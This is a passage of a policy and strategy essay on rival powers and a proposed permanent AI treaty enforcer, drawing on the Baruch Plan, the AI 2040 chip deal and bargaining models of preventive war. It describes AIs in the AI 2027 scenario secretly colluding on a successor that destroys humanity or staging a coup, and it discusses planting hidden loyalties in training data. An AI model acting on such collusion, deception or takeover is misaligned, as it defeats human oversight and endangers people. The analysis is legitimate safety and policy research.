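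Fearon's evidence is suggestive, and he calls his assessment preliminary. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the crucial concessions in May 1967, just before the American delegation's legal authority to bargain expired. Border disputes, which both sides expect to settle permanently, can last for generations, while central banks quickly agree to support a currency together for a few weeks. Tingley finds a related effect. When one side expects to lose bargaining strength, the chance of fighting rises with the chance that the two sides will keep dealing with each other.

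A code set to expire would lower the stakes, but only if both sides believed it would expire. This is a point in favour of the short-lived constitutions that MacAskill proposed.

### Checking a machine's loyalties

An AGI that upholds a constitution, as MacAskill described for Forethought, could also uphold a treaty between two countries. The countries would need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides, including those in robots, had the goal of upholding the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's neural weights well enough to identify its goals. Both countries might want such a treaty to avoid the damage of conflict, though he adds that desirable treaties need not last forever.

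Verifying an agreement on a shared enforcer would be much harder than anything arms inspectors have done. The superpowers were able to limit missiles in 1972 because satellites let each side count the other's launchers without entering the country. There is no comparable way to inspect an AI's goals from outside. Each side would have to search the enforcer for hidden loyalties and also make sure that the other had no army of unexamined machines elsewhere.

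The two sides would probably not be equally good at inspecting the system. If American researchers understood AI better than Chinese ones, they could hide things in it that Chinese inspectors would miss, and the Chinese would know this. An inspection that found nothing would then reassure the Chinese less than the Americans, even though the Chinese would need the reassurance more.

Inspectors also learn things they are not supposed to. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use inspections to spy, Khrushchev replied, according to Fearon, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Opening an advanced AI to a rival's engineers would show them how to build one. It might also help them defeat the enforcer, since anyone with a copy of its weights could spend years privately searching for inputs that made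 it misbehave.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has discussed a way for two AI systems with different goals to avoid some of these problems. They would build a new AI together, with goals that are an agreed compromise between theirs. Both would watch every step of its construction, then transfer all their resources to it. Neither would have to reveal its own internal workings to prove what its goals are, and they could design the new AI to be easy to check.

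Governments could try something similar, with teams from both countries assembling the training data together and training the enforcer on chips that both had inspected. Each could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to confirm that it got the same weights. This would show that the builders had followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure was harmless. If one side had planted examples in the data that taught the AI a secret loyalty, the reruns would reproduce it. The states would also have to agree on how far the compromise favored each side, which is the same haggling as in Fearon's model. And they would have to trust that neither was keeping anything back from the transfer.

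The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings, and in both, AIs use a treaty to betray someone. In one, the American and Chinese AIs are both secretly misaligned. They offer to end the arms race by designing a joint successor that will work for all humanity, but its real goals are a compromise between theirs, and it later wipes out humanity. In the other, only the Americans have made their AI trustworthy. It draws China into a false deal, and the Chinese AI later organises a bloodless coup that replaces its own government with a pro-American one. Matolcsi counts this as a kind of war, and thinks a more obvious war would be more likely in reality.

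These are stories, so they aren't evidence that AIs would behave this way, but they do show a weak point. Each government relied on its own AI to negotiate and check a treaty that people couldn't follow. A government that needs a superintelligence to inspect the enforcer must first be sure it can trust that superintelligence. Human-level systems would be easier to check, and governments could compare reports from several built by different teams.

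### Giving up the means to resist

Even if both sides accept the code and their inspectors find nothing wrong, they can't be certain that the inspectors didn't miss something. Matolcsi's treaty enforcer has to be strong enough to stop either side from leaving, so governments have to give up the means of resisting it before seeing how it behaves when nobody can resist.

Handing power over gradually would help less than one might expect. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of military strength, and that strength simply adds up. At every step, each country transfers ten units to the enforcer.

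| Step | Each country | Enforcer | What the enforcer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | Defeat neither country |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | Defeat either country alone |
| 6 | 40 | 120 | Defeat both together |

Both countries could watch an honest enforcer for several steps and still pull out. But if the enforcer were secretly loyal to one of them, the other would be in danger after the first step, when it would have 90 units against the 110 held by its rival and the enforcer together. A disloyal enforcer might also behave perfectly until the sixth step, so good behaviour in the first five would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

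Matolcsi accepts that this would take a great deal of trust. He also thinks a peaceful treaty might demand better alignment than winning a war would, because a country at war could keep its AIs in laboratories designing weapons, whereas a treaty enforcer has to act on its own in the outside world. He replies that keeping the peace is a narrow job. The machines have to prevent invasions, terrible weapons and the building of smarter AIs, which doesn't require solving deep questions of philosophy. He says he would trust some people to do the job even if their minds were uploaded to computers and copied a billion times. He thinks engineers with a few years for experiments could plausibly build human-level AIs that were about as trustworthy.

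He contrasts this with plans to go straight on to superintelligence. In those plans, AIs have to design successively smarter AIs until nobody can follow their thinking, and they may be so persuasive that the idea of impartial advice no longer makes sense. In a discussion under the essay, he imagined an army of AIs about as smart and well-meaning as the average researcher at an AI company. He thought that, with some clever checks and balances, they might keep the peace quite well, but he would be much more scared of letting them decide when it was safe to build something smarter.

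Giving the enforcer a narrow job is a good answer to the fear that it will misunderstand that job. It does much less to prevent sabotage, because someone who can plant a hidden loyalty can plant it just as well in a machine with a narrow job. Even with narrow aims, the machines would have to be able to beat every army on Earth.

To make joining attractive, Matolcsi would let countries that entered the deal keep their sovereignty, and nuclear powers that dismantled their arsenals might get a somewhat larger share of future resources than similar countries that had no nuclear weapons. After disarming, though, a country could not force anyone to hand over that share. It could rely on the promise only if it was part of the system's code, which gives rivals another term to negotiate and verify. If countries refused to join, he suggests that the coalition might have to disable their weapons, perhaps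 with bee-sized drones that cut the wires of their nuclear missiles. A government that expected this would be choosing between joining and losing its weapons anyway.

### The Baruch Plan

Great powers have seriously discussed something comparable once, in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked a group of experts for a plan. The experts, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not work. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous reactors.

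*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the experts also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be much worse off than the others if the arrangement broke down. A permanent enforcer could not include this safeguard, because states that could recover their strength after a breakdown could also cause one.

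President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal at the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union couldn't build one. Baruch's speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed a tougher version of the experts' plan. The Authority would own or manage everything dangerous and license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went well beyond the experts' report.

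Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different plan.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A working system of control | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once control is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the Authority | No international ownership |
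| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Removed for atomic violations | Kept |

Each side wanted the other to take the bigger risk first. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to reveal their only two bargaining assets, their uranium deposits and the state of their research, both unknown to the Americans, before the United States decided whether to proceed. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

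Baruch put most of his effort into the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council said. They were probably right about 1946, when any punishment could only have come from national armies. The veto would matter much more with an autonomous enforcer, which could attack a violator while governments were still arguing. Any government that could veto the enforcer's actions could break the code safely. If no government had a veto, the great powers would have to agree in advance to let a machine make war on them.

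The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested offering permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. On 31 December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote in effect ended it. OSTI, an information office of the US Energy Department, calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

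Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet Union's larger army in Europe, and many of them expected to keep their monopoly for years. The two countries were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet atomic spies. Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans as a threat to his state's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy could have saved the talks unless the wider circumstances had been radically different.

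Historians disagree about how sincere the participants were. The experts behind the original report seem to have believed in it. Baruch may have toughened it to protect American security, to keep private companies in the nuclear industry, or to avoid looking like a messenger for other people's ideas, and the historian Shane Maddock has suggested that the plan was a propaganda ploy from the start. According to the Wilson Center article, Stalin's close attention to the talks doesn't show that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. According to OSTI, the Soviet Union said it abstained because Baruch's proposal did not prohibit the bomb. In a United Nations record, the Soviet delegation described the Atomic Energy Commission's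 task as preparing proposals both to prohibit atomic weapons and to set up international control of atomic energy.

Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached, in which case there was no deal to find. Fearon thinks they were holding out for a better deal. He quotes a June 1955 memo in which the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever and that the United States should not give away its bargaining power for little in return. If Fearon is right, the two sides could have raced for decades despite a shared interest in stopping.

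The Baruch Plan is a single case, and some of it doesn't carry over to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies are developing most AI, and that nuclear work is easier to detect. More nuclear weapons also add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. These differences mostly make agreement on AI harder. Two others may make it easier, since the great powers know more about each other now than they did in 1946, and China in 2026 isn't facing a rival that alone has the decisive technology, as Stalin was. But countries would have given up less under the Baruch Plan than under a permanent enforcer, because each would have kept its army.

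### The deal in *AI 2040*

The American–Chinese deal in *AI 2040* (July 2026) is designed to avoid the Baruch Plan's problem by requiring very little trust at first. *Introducing Plan A* describes it as "trustless", meaning that each side should gain even if the other cheats as hard as it can. Huge data centres are difficult to hide, and sales records show where most other AI chips went, so the planners estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would move these chips to sites that both could audit, and then raise the permitted level of AI together.

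The deal relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could cripple the other's AI if it caught the other cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips there would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada. Without such a threat, the enormous stock of chips built up during the slowdown would be dangerous, because whoever broke the deal could use it to develop superintelligence far faster than anyone could today.

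This arrangement doesn't require either side to surrender. Rodriguez and Cox describe the decade of delay as a time for solving alignment while "keeping the whole thing reversible". That makes it much easier to sign than a treaty with a permanent enforcer, but also much easier to leave. The planners themselves estimate about a 48% chance that it will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

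Verification would also get harder with time. The hidden 1.5% of chips might be enough to produce a superintelligence after a decade or more, and sooner if researchers found more efficient methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered what would happen if both governments learned how to run a superintelligence on a small number of chips. Either could then do so secretly, and the deal would survive only if both feared misaligned AI enough to hold back without being watched.

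Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even perfect monitoring would leave the main problem unsolved. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. The deal attracts China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but Friedman thinks Washington would be least willing to make these concessions. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Friedman also thinks the system isn't really trustless, because each side has to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, and the people who settle disputes.

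The scenario says little about how rivals would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that a treaty is supposed to replace this sort of confrontation. Radar can show both sides that somebody has launched a nuclear missile, but only a panel of experts could judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they would disagree. The critic suspects that the scenario is deliberately vague about how disputes would be settled, since any voting rule that suited one country would tend to disadvantage the other. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design,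 but that openness and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute.

That reply is fair for a temporary deal, where a bad decision can be reversed or a country can walk out. It works less well for the handover that the scenario places in about 2040, when governments give AIs the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons. If a leader then ordered an unprovoked launch, the AIs would refuse. Matolcsi notes that the story skips over how this handover happens, including what persuades Russia and the other nuclear powers to agree.

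Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, notice of large projects, visits to declared civilian data centres, and the right to withdraw after a set period. Rivals could take these steps without much trust because they could undo them. After ten years of shared research, they would know far more about AI, and perhaps about each other. But the leaders deciding whether to hand over the missiles might not be the ones who signed the original deal, and they could not reverse their decision.

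## Why the prospect of one gives rivals a reason to attack first

Failing to agree doesn't by itself lead to war. After the Baruch Plan collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades without fighting each other directly. War is an odd choice for any government that thinks about consequences, because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in.

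Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the central puzzle about war as why governments fight when a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100. One has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. The stronger country can expect 60 from a war and the weaker one 20. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80. Such deals exist under very broad conditions, so a good explanation of a war has to show why the two governments didn't reach one.

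One reason is that each government knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and can gain by exaggerating them. It often can't prove its strength, because explaining how it would win would help the other side prepare. This could be a serious problem for a country with advanced AI, since a convincing demonstration might show its rival how to copy or counter the AI.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have a motive to break the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both ideas to a race for superintelligence and finds commitment problems the greater danger. They are also harder to solve. More open diplomacy can reduce secrecy, but two sides with a commitment problem may fight even if they understand each other perfectly.

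Fearon's third possible explanation for war is that some prizes seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over such prizes are really commitment problems too. Rivals who can't split a prize could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots with the same odds, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Two countries that each want to own the only unbeatable enforcer face this problem.

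### Fear of the peace that follows

In Fearon's account, a declining country starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later, as people often say. This can happen even if the rival isn't especially greedy and doesn't want a war, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its stronger bargaining position once it has one.

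A small model shows how this would work with an enforcer. Two powers share benefits worth 1 per period, for ever. Each values the next period's benefits at 95% of this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1/0.05 = 20. One of them, the builder, will finish an enforcer next period. Its rival could start a war now, with a 30% chance of winning and keeping everything, at a cost of 2. To the rival, war is worth

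0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4

If the rival waits, the most the builder can give it now is all of this period's benefits, worth 1. From then on it gets whatever share *m* the enforcer's owner leaves it. Waiting is worth

1 + *m* × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 1 + 19*m*

If the rival expects a share of 0.05, waiting is worth 1.95 and it attacks. It waits only if it expects a share above 3/19, or about 0.16.

The builder also loses from the war. If its costs are 2 as well, it can expect 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, so the two powers together get 16 out of 20. Both would prefer a permanent 70–30 split, which would give them 14 and 6. The builder could sincerely offer this split, but once the enforcer is running, the rival has no way to punish the builder for breaking its promise.

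Now suppose that the builder's dominance ends after a while and the rival regains a share of 0.3.

| Periods of dominance | Value of waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | Wait |
| 10 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 16 | 4.04 | Wait |
| 17 | 3.9 | Attack |
| 50 | 2.3 | Attack |
| For ever | 1.95 | Attack |

In every row, the rival has the same military odds, suffers the same damage from war and is treated the same way by the enforcer, yet it tolerates a short period of domination and fights to avoid a long one. It can also tolerate a permanent enforcer if it is guaranteed at least 16%, so the attack depends on both permanence and the lack of such a guarantee. The attack also depends on how much the rival values the future. If it valued next period's benefits at only 80% of this period's, war would be worth −0.5 to it and it would never attack.

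Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting next period whenever the stronger side demanded too much, it would keep some bargaining power and wouldn't need to attack now. Such a commitment wouldn't help against an enforcer, because fighting next period would be hopeless.

### Large, sudden shifts

Powell shows that preventive wars have the same underlying cause as some other wars that look quite different. Let *B* be the total value of what two sides are dividing, *M*₁ and *M*₂ what each can secure by using force now, *M*₁′ what the rising side can secure next period, and *δ* the discount factor. Peace breaks down if

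*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left side is the shift in power over one period, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. In the enforcer example, the builder can secure 12 by force now and 19 next period, when the enforcer lets it keep 95% of everything. The shift is 0.95 × 19 − 12 = 6.05, which is more than the 4 saved by peace, so there is a war.

The rival's decision depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose an ordinary arms build-up raised the builder's chance of winning a war from 70% to 95%, with war still reducing each side's payoff by 2. If this happened in one period, the rival could get at most 3.85 by waiting, slightly less than the 4 it expects from war, so it would attack. If it happened in two equal steps, the rival could get up to about 4.66 and would wait, because it would have more time to collect concessions while it was still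 strong.

Those figures assume that the builder later takes only what it could have won by fighting and lets the rival keep everything that peace saves. In Fearon's version, the stronger side takes as much as it can, and a rise from 70% to 75% would then cause a war. The safe amount of growth depends heavily on how much restraint the rival expects from the builder afterwards.

Concessions can cause the same trouble when they change the balance of power. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small transfer of land changes their military odds only slightly. One side keeps asking for a little more, and the other always slightly prefers conceding to fighting. But bargaining can break down over a piece of land that sharply improves its owner's odds, such as one with a mountain pass. An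 enforcer would reach a similar threshold when it first became able to beat a rival's army, so rivals might cooperate through years of construction and then fight over the last part.

A first-strike advantage is another kind of sudden shift, because a side that keeps talking gives that advantage to the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two countries are in a dispute over a prize, and each has a 70% chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 30% chance if the other does. If their combined losses from war were worth less than 40% of its value, at least one of them would gain by attacking, however they split the prize. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

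### Sabotaging a rival's AI

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they think those powers would respond with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on the computers that train its AI and their power supplies. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction. The chip deal in *AI 2040* relies on a similar threat.

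One weakness of the analogy is that nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a country can avoid it by not attacking, while sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI. The country that carries out the threat is therefore starting the fight, relying on its own judgement of how far the project has got. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war for this purpose and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

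MAIM would also have no natural end. Powell describes how war can start without a shift in power, when a country expects holding off an enemy indefinitely to cost more than removing it once. If watching and sabotaging a rival's projects cost 0.2 per period forever, the total in the model would be 4, so a war that settled the matter at a cost of 3 would look better. The same comparison could make an enforcer attractive to a country tired of keeping watch indefinitely.

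*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But if China's leaders understand it, they have a reason to attack before the Americans finish. The race avoids a serious risk of war only if the rival doesn't realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it might win. A rival that didn't realise what was at stake would contradict the assumptions behind racing, and Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size probably couldn't be kept secret.

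The remaining danger is a close race, in which the stronger power may attack while it still has a military lead. Suppose the two powers in the model are both trying to build the enforcer. They split this period's benefits 70–30, and from next period the winner takes 95%. If the weaker power's chance of finishing first is *w*, it can expect 1.25 + 17.1*w* from the race. It would rather race than fight if *w* is above about 16%, while the stronger power would rather race only if *w* is below about 39%. Neither attacks between those figures, at least if each knows the odds.

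In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash (2025) use three scenarios to examine whether leaders would act this way. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what it was worth and have better weapons to protect it with. So the builder of an enforcer might attack first to stop a competitor from finishing another one.

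Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in RAND's analysis: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, how much they would lose by taking it, and whether they think conflict is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit for whoever develops it first. An enforcer would meet nearly all these conditions by design. AI that spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would be much less alarming, because countries that were behind would expect to catch up.

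### Which game the rivals are playing

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would produce the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both do it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation worse. Repetition usually supports cooperation because each side can threaten to retaliate later. Fearon's gunslingers suggest that it might not help here because someone who has been permanently eliminated can't retaliate.

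Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to everything else and races only if it expects the other to. An agreement to hold back can then work as long as each side can verify that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need penalties, because each side would cheat even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

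Which game the governments are playing depends on how dangerous winning would be. In the model, an equal share of everything is worth 10 and dominance is worth 19. A government that could race unopposed would still prefer to share if it saw more than about a 47% chance that racing would end in a disaster that left it with nothing. The disaster could be a war, an AI that nobody could control, or a coup by whoever ran the project. Most governments have probably not decided whether the risk is that high. Two governments could also disagree about it, so that one wants assurance that its rival won't race while the other is looking for a chance to race.

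### What a rival would have to believe

A rival has a reason to attack only if it thinks the enforcer is likely enough to work. Suppose the rival in the model thinks the enforcer might fail, which would leave the rival with its 30% share. Waiting is then worth 6.7 to the rival if the enforcer fails and 1.95 if it works. The rival attacks only if it puts the chance that the enforcer works above about 57%.

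China's leaders may not be close to that. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed not to achieve AGI but to use AI as a powerful tool. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. CNAS also doubts that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant, since that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power.

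In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests another reason China might wait. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Attacking the project would then destroy something they hoped to steal. This strategy makes sense for most technologies, but it wouldn't work for an enforcer programmed to stop anyone from building a competitor.

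Leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. To Clark, it seems wrong to keep politicians uninformed about a technology this important, but convincing them of its power may make an attack more likely. People who want an enforcer can hardly follow Mueller's advice, because to recommend one they have to say that it would be unbeatable and permanent, which is what would frighten a rival most.

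### Seeing it coming

A rival also has to notice the project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders have much more trouble telling what they are used for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike and so intertwined that checking one would mean exposing secrets about the other. The two views are partly compatible, since the first concerns an unusually large project and the second concerns AI in general. But a superintelligence project would be harder to distinguish if companies could train the system on the same computers that serve their customers.

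The timing of an attack is the hardest thing for a rival to judge. CNAS divides the race into phases, such as one country being on the verge of AGI and one country having it, but warns that these might be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. A rival therefore risks starting a war it might not have needed if it attacks too early, or attacking something it can't beat if it waits too long.

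In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Powell's condition gives Brundage some support, since a fast shift is harder to bargain over than a slow one. A project could in principle move too fast for a rival to react, but a rival that expected no warning would have to decide sooner and on weaker evidence. Secrecy has the same drawback, because a government that can't see into a closed project may assume the worst.

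### What a strike could achieve

The war in the model is decisive, whereas most attacks on an AI project would only delay it. Suppose the rival has 30% of the benefits now and would fall to 5% when the enforcer started next period. Delaying the start by two periods would be worth about 0.46 to the rival, and delaying it by five about 1.07. To justify a cost of 2, the delay would have to last 11 periods. So a strike that only causes delay is worthwhile mainly if its cost is low, and the rival might have to strike repeatedly.

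Mueller lists cyberattacks, bribing or threatening staff, assassinations and missile strikes among the possible methods of sabotage, and points out that a low chance of success doesn't deter an attack that takes almost no resources to try. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but hitting some in the Gulf is very different from disabling an AI industry spread across a nuclear power's own territory. Builders can also keep copies of an AI's weights elsewhere, so bombing the machines might destroy computing power without destroying the AI.

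*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the temptation to attack first by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The idea borrows from the Cold War, when nuclear forces were built to survive a first strike. RAND's earlier work on preventive attack likewise recommended spreading AI development over many protected data centres. Mueller notes that the builder has to pay for such protection in advance, and that it may be worth little if some weak points remain, because an attacker can target them.

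Protection also takes away a rival's best means of restraining the builder. MAIM depends on each side being able to damage the other's AI, and Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. A resilient data centre is no threat if its AI does ordinary work, but if it is about to run an enforcer, a rival may want to strike before the builder finishes protecting it. Resilience therefore works best if it is in place well before anyone thinks dominance is near.

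Threatening to respond in kind has a different problem, which is that it may not deter a country that is losing the race. Mueller, drawing on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), points out that such a country might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its rival's better ones. The threatened punishment therefore has to be worse than losing an AI industry, which makes it more likely to start a larger war.

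American analysts now discuss attacks by the United States. CNAS wants American policymakers to run an exercise on halting a Chinese AGI project, covering when and how to intervene. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to an AI-written entry in an OECD incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank suggested bombing Chinese data centres, and critics called this reckless. An exercise would not commit the United States to a strike, and it might persuade the participants that a strike would fail. But Chinese officials can read the recommendation and might reasonably respond by hiding or protecting their projects.

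### Nuclear weapons on both sides

The builder's nuclear weapons might deter a rival from attacking. The rival's own nuclear weapons might also protect it after the builder has succeeded, in which case it would have much less reason to attack.

Fearon himself argues for the latter in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power that had prepared properly. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden bombs at almost the same moment, and couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, every step would work only 37% of the time. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, move launchers at random or put missile submarines in a lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Even perfect missile defence wouldn't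 stop bombs already smuggled into the attacker's cities.

Economic strength matters less against a country that can do this. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. In Fearon's comparison, nuclear weapons turn a confrontation from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, where the side that cares more may accept more risk.

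Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thinks superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, he argues, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces before the enemy could use those forces.

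Fearon's argument, especially his point that nobody could test such an attack, is more convincing for the next few years than for superintelligence that has had decades to develop. He concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His countermeasures also take time to build, so a sudden advance might be more dangerous than a larger but gradual one.

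The disagreement matters more for an enforcer than for most uses of AI. If Fearon is right, nobody could impose an unbeatable enforcer on a well-prepared nuclear power, and a rival that attacked to prevent one would be making a terrible mistake. If Aschenbrenner is right, the builder could impose one, and the rival's fear would be justified. A rival that can't tell who is right might attack, though Fearon thinks few leaders would find a nuclear first strike worth the risk.

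The builder can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for a massive bombardment but not for a computer virus. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited attack, hoping to remove the builder's lead without starting a general war. Mueller agrees that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to draw a nuclear response, and says neither side would know exactly which ones. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

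The threat of annihilation deters a rival more when the rival thinks annihilation would be much worse than living under the enforcer. In the model, the rival expects a payoff of 4 from war and 1.95 from living under the enforcer. If annihilation counts as 0, the rival attacks unless it thinks the chance of annihilation is above 51%. If annihilation counts as −20, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter it. Deterrence is therefore weakest against leaders who think subjugation would be nearly as bad as death, and some leaders may expect the enforcer's owner to remove or kill them.

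### Guaranteeing the loser a share

Fearon points out that a rising power can have a reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. Similarly, European states that gained territory once let others take some as compensation. The builder could share its AI with its rival, or leave its data centres within the rival's reach. Mueller suggests that such reassurance works best when the rewards keep coming and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much to gain by backing out.

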